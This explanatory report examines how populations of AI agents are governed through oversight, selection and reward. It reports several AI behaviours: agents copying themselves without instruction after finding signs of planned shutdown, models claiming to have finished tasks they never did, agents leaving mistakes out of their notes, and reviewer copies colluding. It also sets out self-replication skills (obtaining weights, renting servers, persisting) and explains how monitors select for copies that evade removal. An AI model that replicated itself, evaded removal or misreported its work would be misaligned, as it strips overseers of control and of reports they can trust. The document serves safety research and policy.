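# Governing populations of AI agents: oversight, selection and reward when agents are copied and interact

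## What does it mean to govern a population of AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. It may search files, run programs, send messages or place orders. Companies now run thousands of these agents. Many share one underlying model, work on parts of the same job, read each other's output and compete for the same computing power, and some can start new agents. Governing such a population means setting and enforcing rules for the whole group about who may create new agents, who monitors them, which ones keep running, and what an agent gains or loses from its actions towards the others.

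In most safety testing, evaluators try to provoke a single model into bad behaviour and use the results to decide whether to release it. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) argues that this leaves a gap, because an agent can pass every check on its own and still give rise to a population that breaks a collective limit, such as a cap on the number of copies running outside the rules. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and its proofs depend on assumptions that nobody has yet checked against a real deployment. But the gap is easy to see without the proofs, because a test of one agent contains no other agents.

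### One model, many agents

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. A computer uses them to turn an input into an output. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own instructions, memory and task. An agent is an instance that has tools and can keep working towards a goal. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

Starting another instance takes computing power and instructions, but no new training. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this lets developers spread the vast cost of training a leading model over millions of instances.

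A "copy" usually means another instance on servers that the developer or customer controls and can shut down. It can also mean that a person or an agent has moved the weights to another machine, where the owner may have no control. Replication is the creation of any new instance, whether a person, a scheduling program or an agent starts it. Self-replication is replication by an agent without human help. An unauthorised copy is one created in breach of the rules on who may create instances and where. A lineage is a group of agents that descend from one another, each inheriting weights, instructions, notes or code from an earlier one. A population is any set of instances that share resources, communicate, compete or have common descent.

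The best public source on the scale of these populations is *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to Soni's Reuters article, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That count covers one platform at one company and excludes the agents that Anthropic's customers run. Anthropic has trained far fewer than 30,000 models, so most of those agents must have shared their weights with many others.

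Running many agents has a clear appeal for a firm with a backlog of work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a small case from April 2026, in which Anthropic gave nine Claude agents one open-ended problem in AI safety research. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. After 800 hours of combined work and roughly $18,000 of computing, they had closed 97% of the performance gap in the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This is Anthropic's own account of a single task, and the agents worked far more hours in total than the two people.

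### Oversight, selection and reward

A software firm that has to move an old payroll system to a new programming language might give the job to a coding agent and let it launch copies of itself to work on parts of the system in parallel. Each copy would start with its parent's instructions and working notes, and could revise them. (Cadotte uses the same kind of agent as an example; the payroll system is added here.) The firm could influence what happens next in three ways.

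Oversight means seeing what the agents do and being able to step in. The firm can log every command, have a second program screen risky ones, and ask an engineer to read a sample. Anthropic's figures give an idea of how little a person can read at scale. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, an automatic monitor at Anthropic checks every agent action before it takes effect. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A slower system checks records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, of which about 50 reach a human. These numbers come from the company itself, and the low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and track such metrics.

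Selection is any process that leaves some variants with more copies than others, whether or not anyone intends it. The firm selects when it uses one agent's notes as the template for next week's agents, or deletes a copy that keeps breaking the build. It also selects when its scheduler gives more computing time to copies that finish early, even if the engineer who wrote the scheduler only wanted to improve speed.

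Reward is what an agent gains or loses by an action. In training, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In a running deployment, the weights usually stay fixed, and the reward is a resource or a permission, such as a larger computing budget, access to the live database, or the right to launch more copies. Such a reward can work even if the agent has no feelings, either because training or instructions have made the agent's behaviour depend on it, or because agents with bigger budgets make up more of the population.

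Using any one of the levers affects the others. Suppose the firm's monitor shuts down every copy it catches skipping tests. This removes the copies that skip tests in ways the monitor recognises, while those that skip them in other ways keep running and pass their notes to successors. The firm meant only to oversee its agents, but it has also selected among them. Cadotte compares this to antibiotics, which kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to start the next infection. Cadotte advises asking which lineages remain after a safeguard has acted, and how many new descendants can still enter the population.

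Rewards can turn into selection just as easily. If the firm rewards finished modules with computing time, and agents can use that time to launch copies of themselves, the reward scheme determines which agents reproduce. Rewards also change what overseers see. Suppose the firm cuts the budget of any agent whose notes record a mistake. Agents that leave mistakes out of their notes will keep their budgets, and the notes the engineers were relying on will become a less accurate record of what happened. Rewarding agents for reporting each other's faults would help overseers see more of them by giving the firm thousands of extra inspectors, but it would also give agents a motive to make false reports.

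### When copying becomes evolution

A population of agents evolves only when its members vary, inherit traits and reproduce at unequal rates, three conditions that Cadotte takes from biology. When all three hold, traits become more or less common depending on how many descendants their carriers leave. Copying alone does not guarantee all three, so it is not enough to make a population evolve.

In software, variation can come from an edit to the code or instructions, or from what an agent has picked up while working, even if the weights are identical. Two copies of the same model are different variants if one has the note "run the full test suite before each change" and the other has the note "run the tests if there is time". Inheritance is whatever a successor receives from its parent, which may include weights, code, instructions and stored working notes. Unequal reproduction means that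 some variants lead to more new instances than others, for example because they finish sooner, hold more computing power, or produce results an engineer likes.

This can happen quickly. Suppose the payroll firm starts with 99 agents that carry the careful note and one that carries the hasty note. Every agent stops at the end of its round. A careful agent leaves one successor, and a hasty agent leaves two because it works faster. After seven rounds, the firm has 99 careful agents and 128 hasty ones, even though no agent has changed its behaviour and nobody at the firm decided to favour haste.

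Each condition is also a place to intervene. If every new copy starts from the same approved instructions and a blank notebook, hasty notes aren't passed on. If the scheduler gives every lineage the same number of successors, haste can't earn a lineage more of them. But the first measure also discards anything useful the agents had learned, and the second prevents the firm from putting more resources behind the better agents.

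Fitness here is the number of successors a variant actually leaves. Cadotte writes it as *w(z, E)*, the contribution that a lineage with inherited traits *z* makes to later generations in environment *E*. This expression does not include the developer's score. A developer can influence fitness through a benchmark or a rule for choosing parents, but fitness also depends on the rest of the environment, including who holds the computing power and what the monitor misses. For example, the payroll firm's dashboard might rank agents by the quality of their code while the scheduler makes more copies of the fast ones.

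Some research systems are built around these conditions. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Cadotte cites, programs inherit modifications from parent programs, and the system picks some parents more often than others under a rule its developers wrote. A deployed population that evolves without anyone steering it would be a further step. Cadotte notes that establishing such a case would require showing that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants, and he is uncertain when this might happen.

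### How groups of agents fail

A group of agents can go wrong in many ways even if it does not evolve. Hammond and 43 colleagues compiled the broadest classification of these problems for the Cooperative AI Foundation in February 2025. They leave out risks that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system. They sort the remaining failures by whether people wanted the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives agreed.

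Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. For example, two copies of the coding agent might rewrite the same file in incompatible ways, so that neither version runs. Hammond and colleagues deliberately caused this kind of failure with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They trained one version on American driving rules, where drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, where they move left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The experiment proves that this failure is possible, but it can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the mismatch was deliberate and there were only 40 runs.

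Conflict covers agents whose objectives partly differ. The classification uses the term for any outcome in which some agent could have done better without making any other agent worse off. For example, agents from two departments of the payroll firm might each reserve every test server they can in case they need it, leaving most of them idle. The classification draws on GovSim, a test in which groups of language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. All 15 date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

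Collusion is cooperation that people did not want. Hammond and colleagues focus mainly on markets, and one of their historical cases is pricing software at German petrol stations. Collusion against the rules is a more awkward problem for governing agents. For example, a firm might have one copy of an agent review another copy's code, and the reviewer might approve everything. Any safety scheme in which one AI system checks another is vulnerable to this.

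The team expects miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating and at predicting each other. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' objectives, and more capable agents may make them worse.

The classification lists seven risk factors, conditions that can lead to any of the failures. The team does not claim that the list is complete or that its entries never overlap. The right-hand column below applies each factor to the payroll firm.

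| Risk factor | Meaning | At the payroll firm |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack | A copy's log records a fault that the copies building on its work cannot see |
| Network effects | Small changes in agents or their connections alter the whole group's behaviour | A wrong note about tax rules passes from copy to copy |
| Selection pressures | Training, and the choices of those who deploy and use agents, favour some behaviour | Engineers keep reusing the fastest copy's notes |
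| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops | Copies launch helpers because the queue is long, and the helpers lengthen the queue |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on | No agent releases a server, because none can count on getting it back |
| Emergent agency | The group has goals or abilities that no member has | Copies with harmless permissions can together reach the salary records |
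| Multi-agent security | Groups offer attackers new openings | A planted instruction reaches one copy, which forwards it to the rest |

Network effects matter more when thousands of agents run on the same model, because they all share its weaknesses. The report also describes a small experiment on how errors spread. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and answered the same factual questions after each rewrite. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, with no attacker involved.

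Selection pressures are the factor most closely tied to copying. Hammond and colleagues define them as forces that determine which characteristics and behaviours thrive in a system and which disappear over time. They distinguish these from competitive pressures, which can exist even where nothing can adapt. They compare training a single model to the development of one organism. They compare what happens afterwards, when developers, customers and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban, to the survival and reproduction of organisms in an environment. Software can evolve much faster than any animal because developers can rewrite and recombine its parts almost at will, and agents can pass on what they have learned in moments.

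One worry is that such pressures might favour traits that help agents compete with each other. The team thinks it plausible that evolution favoured vengefulness, deception and hostility to outsiders in humans, and that training could favour similar traits in AI systems wherever one agent's gain is another's loss. If the payroll firm keeps only the top tenth of its agents each week, an agent can survive by doing good work or by spoiling the work of other agents. Keeping every agent that meets a fixed standard of quality would remove this reason for sabotage, at least where the agents do not also compete for servers.

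Human data is another source, because models learn from human writing and ratings and can pick up human habits of thought, such as the mistaken belief that one side's gain in a negotiation is always the other's loss.

The remaining concern is that competition can make agents more capable. Competing agents expose each other's weaknesses, and each improvement on one side makes the problem harder for the other. Developers have used this process deliberately. AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, improved by playing against itself. Agents in a simulated game of hide and seek developed sophisticated tool use and coordination in the same way, and in another experiment an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared channel. Outside such controlled settings, agents would compete without anyone choosing the game.

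Most of this rests on analogy and results from small simulated worlds, as the team acknowledges fairly frankly. In early 2025, research had largely not established whether agents become more prone to conflict when developers reward them for beating their peers rather than for absolute performance. The same report called groups of advanced agents "still relatively rare", nineteen months before Anthropic's count of 30,000.

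## Can AI agents copy themselves, and would they then evolve?

Every copy in the payroll example ran on servers that the firm could switch off. For a population to evolve outside human control, its agents would have to set up copies on other machines and keep them running without their owner's help. By 2025, agents could do a good part of this in laboratory tests, though the testers usually gave them some initial help. There is a separate dispute, mostly among biologists and philosophers, about whether such copies would then evolve and whether evolution would make them dangerous.

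### Testing the parts separately

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills behind self-replication. Its researchers began with the outcome they feared, an agent spreading copies of itself across the internet, and worked backwards to the abilities this would require. Engineers trace the possible causes of a reactor accident in much the same way. The researchers ended up with four abilities:

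- obtaining resources, meaning the money or computing power to run a copy
- obtaining weights, meaning getting the model's own weights out of the place where its developer keeps them
- replicating onto computers, meaning installing the model and its tools on a new machine and starting them
- persisting, meaning keeping access to the new machine for a long time without coming back under human control

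*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, has 86 tasks in 20 families, though AISI's accompanying blog post of the same name gives 65 tasks in its text and 86 in a caption. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is generous, since an agent that fails 93% of the time can still score above 50%. Allowing ten attempts may be fair for opening an account with a server company, but it is much less fair for taking weights from a company that is watching for theft, because one failed attempt could raise the alarm.

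The models did well when they had a clear interface to work with, such as when renting a server or making a cryptocurrency payment. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the test that imitated financial firms' identity checks, although AISI expected newer image generators to change that. They struggled to get past realistic defences around model weights and to set up a copy that would keep running. Some of the failures may have had causes other than a lack of ability, because AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, skip steps that looked unethical, or notice that the environment was a simulation and refuse to go on.

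AISI designed RepliBench to test the component skills of self-replication, because a model that lacks those skills probably cannot copy itself. AISI does not claim that a model which passes every test could combine the skills to copy itself.

Scores have risen quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 task families over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought these models unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require completing several in a row without being noticed. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, and the models were weakest at the later stages, installing copies and keeping access to them. But agents have improved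 a great deal since those 2025 models, so 60% probably understates what the leading models of 2026 could do on the same tasks.

### Copying from start to finish

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested the whole sequence at once, and their results look more alarming. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, they gave 32 AI systems ten attempts each, and 11 succeeded at least once. Two succeeded seven times. Another, which succeeded three times, used a model small enough to run on a mid-range personal computer.

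The phrase "no human intervention" in the title applies only to what happened after the task began. The researchers told each system to replicate itself and supplied the credentials for a service that would allocate a second machine. The model's weights were already on the first machine, in a labelled folder next to the programs for running them, and the second machine had a suitable processor. Both were virtual computers on one physical server, and no defender tried to stop the copying. The systems did face some obstacles, because the researchers withheld the instructions for starting the system and left necessary software off the list of requirements. An attempt succeeded if the model and its agent program were both running on the second machine and the copy answered a greeting.

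In RepliBench's terms, the Fudan team gave the models the weights and most of the resources and did not require the copy to last, so its test mostly measured whether a model could install a copy. This may explain why the result conflicts with tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which found that their own leading models could complete only a few of the key steps. Because the models that succeeded at Fudan rank well below OpenAI's o1 on public leaderboards, Pan and colleagues suspect that the companies' tests understated what their models could do. That is possible, but an easier task at Fudan would produce the same pattern.

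All 32 systems ran on models whose weights anyone can download. Pan and colleagues chose such models because an agent that depends on a company's remote model cannot make an independent copy of itself. It can copy its instructions and tools, but the copy stops working if the company turns off the model. With a downloadable model, people can already make as many copies as they like. The experiment showed that an agent can also copy itself, and that agents with better models succeed more often. Success correlated at 0.69 with a model's score on LiveBench, a test of general ability, and no system with a score below about 39 succeeded.

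The individual success rates are much less certain. Seven successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The paper is also inconsistent about how many systems succeeded, giving nine in one passage instead of 11.

Pan and colleagues also report that in some runs, a system working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. This result matters more for the argument about evolution because it bears on whether an agent would copy itself, while the other tests bear only on whether it could. The researchers had set up the situation, though, so the runs are evidence that such behaviour can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary work. AISI's later report states that there is not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The two groups apparently disagree about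 whether a shutdown threat set up by researchers counts as a prompt.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a technical report from February 2026, studies copying in the context of routine server work. An agent is asked to keep a model service running smoothly as demand changes, and one way to do that is to start more copies. In a newer version of the task, an automatic process periodically shuts down some of the running services to reclaim their computing power, so the agent is constantly at risk of being shut down.

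An advantage of this design is that the agent is assigned a task other than self-replication. But an operator who asks for a reliable service normally wants the agent to start new instances, so a test that only counted copies would mistake good service for escape. The report describes clearer signs of escape, such as an agent that ignores a quota, disregards an instruction not to multiply, or hides its copies.

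### Paying for the next copy

Even a successful copy needs computing power, and somebody has to pay for it. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the National University of Singapore and Berkeley, ask what it would take for an agent to cover this expense by itself. They define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight (operational independence). It earns and spends enough to keep itself running (resource autonomy). It can move or copy itself between machines, so that no single party can easily shut it down (persistence). It can change its own behaviour, tools or strategy when conditions change (adaptive capability).

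They expect these properties to arrive in stages, and each stage makes the agent harder to stop.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks on accounts and computing power that a sponsor provides | End the process or cancel the credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and cover its own costs | Shut down the machine or account it runs on |
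| 3. Replicating | Start copies elsewhere and pass on its keys, policies and memory | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Adaptive | Revise its own strategies, tools and code | Remove copies faster than new ones appear, while they adjust to the removals |

An agent reaches Level 2 when its expected revenue covers its operating costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

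The costs are, in order, running the model, using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work. The evidence on revenue is thin. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a different system whose model cost roughly a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. An agent with that income and that running cost would clear about $32 in a week of continuous work, before any other expenses. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects, the agents they cite completed 2.5% of projects to a professional standard. Agents also accumulate errors over long tasks, and their attempts to improve themselves can break things that used to work. Qu and colleagues still call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, arguing that most of the components already exist.

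Level 3 depends on a race between copying and removal:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Here λ is a rate, so copies must appear faster than defenders take them down. As an example with invented numbers, consider a standard model of births and deaths in which each copy starts 0.3 new copies a day on average, and defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.2 per copy per day. The expected population doubles about once a week, but a lineage that begins with one copy still has a two-in-three chance of dying out, because defenders may remove the early copies before they multiply. With ten copies at the start, the chance is below 2%. So catching the first few copies helps far more than catching the same number later.

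Who holds the money also affects who keeps control of the copies. Qu and colleagues compare copies that keep all their earnings, copies that share a wallet with their developer, and copies that pay the developer part of their surplus. The researchers expect developers to prefer the arrangements that pay them. A shared wallet would also let the developer stop the copies by withdrawing the money.

### From copying to natural selection

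An agent that makes perfect copies of itself does not evolve, because selection needs variation. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of evolution, since some spread more than others but they do not mutate. The Fudan copies were also meant to match their originals. The adaptive capability, one of the four properties of a self-sovereign agent, supplies the missing variation.

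Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection can act on AI systems long before any of them reproduce by themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, the same three that Cadotte uses: variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction. He argues that AI development in a competitive economy meets them because there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. In a set of lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) adds that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. He concludes that future AI agents will have selfish tendencies, which will erode human control.

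Hendrycks draws on biology to argue that selection would favor selfish AI agents. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or where helpers get something in return, and he doubts that either would apply between people and AI systems far more capable than they are. Companies and governments would add to the pressure by adopting whichever agents outperform their rivals' agents, even deceptive ones. Hendrycks therefore considers the danger less speculative than the usual story of one machine seizing power. If the three conditions hold, selection is already at work, and only its strength is uncertain.

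Boudry and Friederich accept that the three conditions hold for AI agents but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions. Dogs vary, puppies inherit temperament, and breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from breeding. Yet many breeds have become the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. They say his premises establish selection in a broad sense that includes any unequal copying, but his conclusion follows only if selection is blind, meaning that no one chooses what survives. Hendrycks had set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it has little theoretical importance in biology. They reply that the distinction is crucial for predicting which traits will spread.

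They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as a matter of degree along several dimensions. AI development is far from the textbook case. Engineers make large, planned changes, while changes in biological evolution are mostly small and random. Companies borrow from each other, so lines of descent mix. Above all, people decide which systems to build, release and retire. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction, and AI systems meet that test. The philosophers add that this doesn't make them safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

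A market is a harder case for Boudry and Friederich because it has no single breeder. Competition might push every company towards riskier systems even if none of them wanted that. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer in competitive industries under pressure from customers, regulators and the courts. But those pressures work because people notice a plane crash and someone has to pay for it. A coding agent that skips tests and leaves a tidy log may cause no visible trouble for months, and meanwhile the firm has good reason to make more copies of it. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than a reactor and that engineers understand it less well. They think this makes AI harder to regulate, but see no reason why it would favour selfishness.

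The payroll example suggests a larger gap in the domestication argument. The firm had complete control over reproduction, but the hasty notes still spread because its scheduler favoured speed and nobody had thought about the consequences. Darwin described something similar among farmers and called it unconscious selection. Someone can control which agents reproduce without choosing which traits spread, and domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense guarantees only control over reproduction.

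### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher published *Evolvable AI* in the journal *PNAS*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. Software has already produced such ecosystems on a small scale. In Tierra, a sealed digital world, programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time over many generations, and parasites and arms races appeared without anyone designing them.

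Everyone in this debate considers an uncontrolled ecosystem of AI systems dangerous. Boudry and Friederich's original paper said that AI systems competing and reproducing without supervision could pose a grave danger to human societies. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his co-authors accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* points out that they don't go as far as Hendrycks, who thinks Darwinian evolution of AI is already under way.

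Researchers disagree about whether people who breed AI systems can stay in control as the systems become more capable. Farmers bred cows for milk and beet for sugar, and neither trait made the animal or plant harder to manage. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can manage animals because they have more of it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, goes further and says that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

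Boudry's counterexample is chess software, which developers have selected for playing strength for decades. It now beats every grandmaster and is no harder to control than before. This is a weak comparison, because a chess program cannot influence how its developers choose the next version, whereas a coding agent may be able to edit the tests they use to judge it. But Boudry is right to separate ability from inclination. An agent can get better at renting servers without becoming more likely to rent them for its own copies. RepliBench measures ability, so a rising score is not evidence that agents have become more inclined to copy themselves.

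Müller and his co-authors also object that domestication assumes a central breeder. Anyone can copy and modify a model with downloadable weights, and users, hobbyists, platforms and criminals will select for different traits. Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way. Thousands of medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan, and he argues that a variety of breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will end up with the same dangerous traits. His reply is reassuring about the average system but less so about self-replication, where a single lineage could be enough to cause harm.

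In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that people breeding a complex AI system can judge it only by its outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, agrees that this carries some risk, but notes that breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. They also got some harmful results they hadn't expected, such as poisonous potato varieties. Rare failures matter more for software because it runs at a much larger scale. If an agent takes 1,000 test actions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000. Anthropic's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions in one month, and at that failure rate a billion decisions would include about three million failures.

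Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about deception. They think deceptive agents could gain leverage over people and use it to acquire further abilities, including the ability to reproduce. Boudry replies that a language model only appears to deceive, because it imitates deceptive people. In biology, a deceiver's genes spread because it gains something by deceiving, but he argues that fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies.

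That may be true of a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory, but not of every population of agents. In the payroll firm, agents that left mistakes out of their notes kept their budgets, and engineers who trusted the notes would use them as templates for new agents. Success at misleading the engineers then directly affects which notes get copied, even if the agents have no wish to deceive. It would still take repeated rounds of copying to produce the gradual build-up that Boudry requires before calling deception Darwinian. He is right that developers tend to retrain models when they catch them deceiving, but developers cannot respond this way to deception they miss.

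If some agents did escape, efforts to remove them would select among them, as the payroll firm's monitor did among its copies. According to the announcement from Szathmáry's institute, only perfect control would avoid this. Suppose a million copies are running and 100 of them have an inherited trick for avoiding removal. In each round, defenders remove 99% of the ordinary copies and 90% of the evasive ones, and then each survivor multiplies into 20. The ordinary copies shrink to a fifth of their number each round, while the evasive copies double. After four rounds there are about 1,600 of each. The total has fallen by more than 99%, so the defenders seem close to success, but the evasive copies keep doubling and number more than 1.6 million ten rounds later.

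In this example, the evasive copies would also dwindle if defenders removed more than 95% of them each round, so control does not have to be perfect. But defenders would have to reach that figure against the most evasive variant, including variants that did not exist when they designed the defence. Because the takedown rate falls as the population changes, the condition for Level 3 of the self-sovereign agent is also more complicated.

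### How near is an uncontrolled population?

Müller and his co-authors think current research is moving closer to the ecosystem scenario, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-modifying coding system mentioned earlier, as one example. Boudry objects that people wrote the coding benchmarks that largely decide which of its agents become parents. His argument is stronger, because the system fits Müller and colleagues' own definition of a breeder scenario even though it changes its own code.

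In their reply, Müller and colleagues instead cite replication tests by Pan and colleagues, in which models copied themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 preprint, in which models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They admit that none of this is a result of evolution, but argue that it could lead to an ecosystem. That reading is reasonable as long as it is stated along with the conditions of the Fudan test. A copy that starts up on a machine supplied by researchers has overcome few of the barriers that a feral population would face, and it still has no source of inherited variation.

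Boudry's claim that AI has been under "total domestication" for its entire history is also too strong. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a live experiment that began in 2024, in which language-model agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, issue digital tokens to pay their costs, and breed successors. A study of the system found that agents survived or died out under real market pressure, and that the behaviour of descendants diverged. People deliberately built Spore.fun, and its agents depend on language models that people developed. But whether an agent leaves successors depends partly on a market, which is much more like an ecosystem than a coding benchmark is.

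It is also unclear how long evolution would take. Boudry thinks a drive for self-preservation would have to come from a programmer or from very many generations of blind selection, which he puts at thousands in one essay and millions in another. If a new generation of agents appeared every hour, 10,000 generations would take about 14 months and a million 114 years. Müller and his co-authors expect AI to need fewer generations than animals do, because agents can pass on what they have learned and can design improvements without waiting for a lucky mutation. Boudry and Friederich find design reassuring, because a process directed by an intelligent agent is no longer blind. But an agent can plan a change to its own code without deciding whether that change will spread. If the agents that survive are the ones that earn money and avoid removal, those traits will become more common, even if each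 agent planned its changes carefully.

Because there is so little agreement about timing, the two sides argue from different attitudes to risk. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against irreversible harm. Since some experts think society could collapse, Müller and colleagues want regulators to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry thinks this principle ignores the harm done by giving up a technology. He blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution, and the ban on a genetically modified rice for tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness. He accepts a narrower version of the principle for irreversible catastrophes, and he supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release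 of self-replicating agents. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable thresholds so that regulators could tell when a system had become evolvable enough to need controls.

Boudry expects that some self-replicating agents will eventually get loose, by accident or because someone releases them, but he doubts that this would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing such a disaster, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Most computer viruses cannot rewrite themselves, however, so the comparison is less reassuring for agents that can. According to the institute's announcement, a population can do harm without being intelligent, as the rabies virus does when it manipulates mammals, and efficient replicators would sooner or later take resources that people need. Boudry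 acknowledges that our own ancestors drove many large, less intelligent species to extinction by hunting them, but he replies that escaped agents would face well-behaved AI systems that people had kept under control. That defence would work only if breeders could keep control of capable AI systems, which Müller and his co-authors doubt.

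## Why can a population be unsafe when every agent passes its checks?

A developer who controls which agents it runs still has to predict what they will do as a group. Checking each agent, line of descent and operating rule separately may not be enough, because the whole can be unsafe even when every part is safe. Cadotte builds four small mathematical models in which this happens.

His single-author preprint contains no data from a deployed population, and its simulations only check the models against their own predictions. The models can therefore be used to prove that it is a mistake to reason from the parts to the whole, but not to estimate how often real agents would meet the conditions. In the models, "unsafe" means only that a rule on copying has failed, whether or not anyone is harmed.

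### A small leak from a growing population

Suppose the payroll firm lets its coding agents launch copies, and a few copies end up on machines where the firm never authorised them to run. The monitor removes these fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every escaped lineage is on its way to dying out. Cadotte follows two groups from one generation to the next, the permitted agents $H$ and the unauthorised copies $U$:

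$$H_{t+1} = aH_t, \qquad U_{t+1} = bU_t + cH_t$$

On average, each permitted agent leaves $a$ permitted successors and $c$ unauthorised ones, and each unauthorised agent leaves $b$ more unauthorised ones, where $b$ is below 1. Biologists call this a source-sink model, because the permitted population (the source) keeps supplying the unauthorised one (the sink), which would decline without it.

To find the number of unauthorised copies in generation $t$, start with none and add up the arrivals. In generation $s$ there are $H_0a^s$ permitted agents, and they produce $cH_0a^s$ unauthorised copies. By generation $t$, that batch has shrunk by a factor of $b$ a total of $t-1-s$ times. The sum of all the batches is

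$$U_t = cH_0\sum_{s=0}^{t-1} a^s b^{\,t-1-s} = H_0c\,\frac{a^t-b^t}{a-b}$$

The second step works because multiplying the sum by $(a-b)$ cancels every term except the first and the last.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a population of 100 permitted agents grows by 50% per generation ($a=1.5$), leaks one unauthorised copy per 100 permitted agents ($c=0.01$), and has a monitor that halves each escaped lineage every generation ($b=0.5$). A lineage has less than one chance in 1,000 of lasting ten generations, but there are still about 58 unauthorised copies after ten generations and 3,325 after 20. The table compares three ways to improve on this.

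| What the firm changes | Unauthorised copies after 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 3,325 |
| It halves the leak rate | 29 | 1,663 |
| It stops every unauthorised copy from reproducing | 38 | 2,217 |
| It holds the permitted population at 100 | 2 | 2 |

Even a perfect response to escaped copies removes only a third of them, because the other two-thirds have just arrived. Halving the leak rate delays their growth by less than two generations. Only a limit on the permitted population stops the growth, and the leak rate then determines the number of escaped copies that remain. The firm therefore has to limit both.

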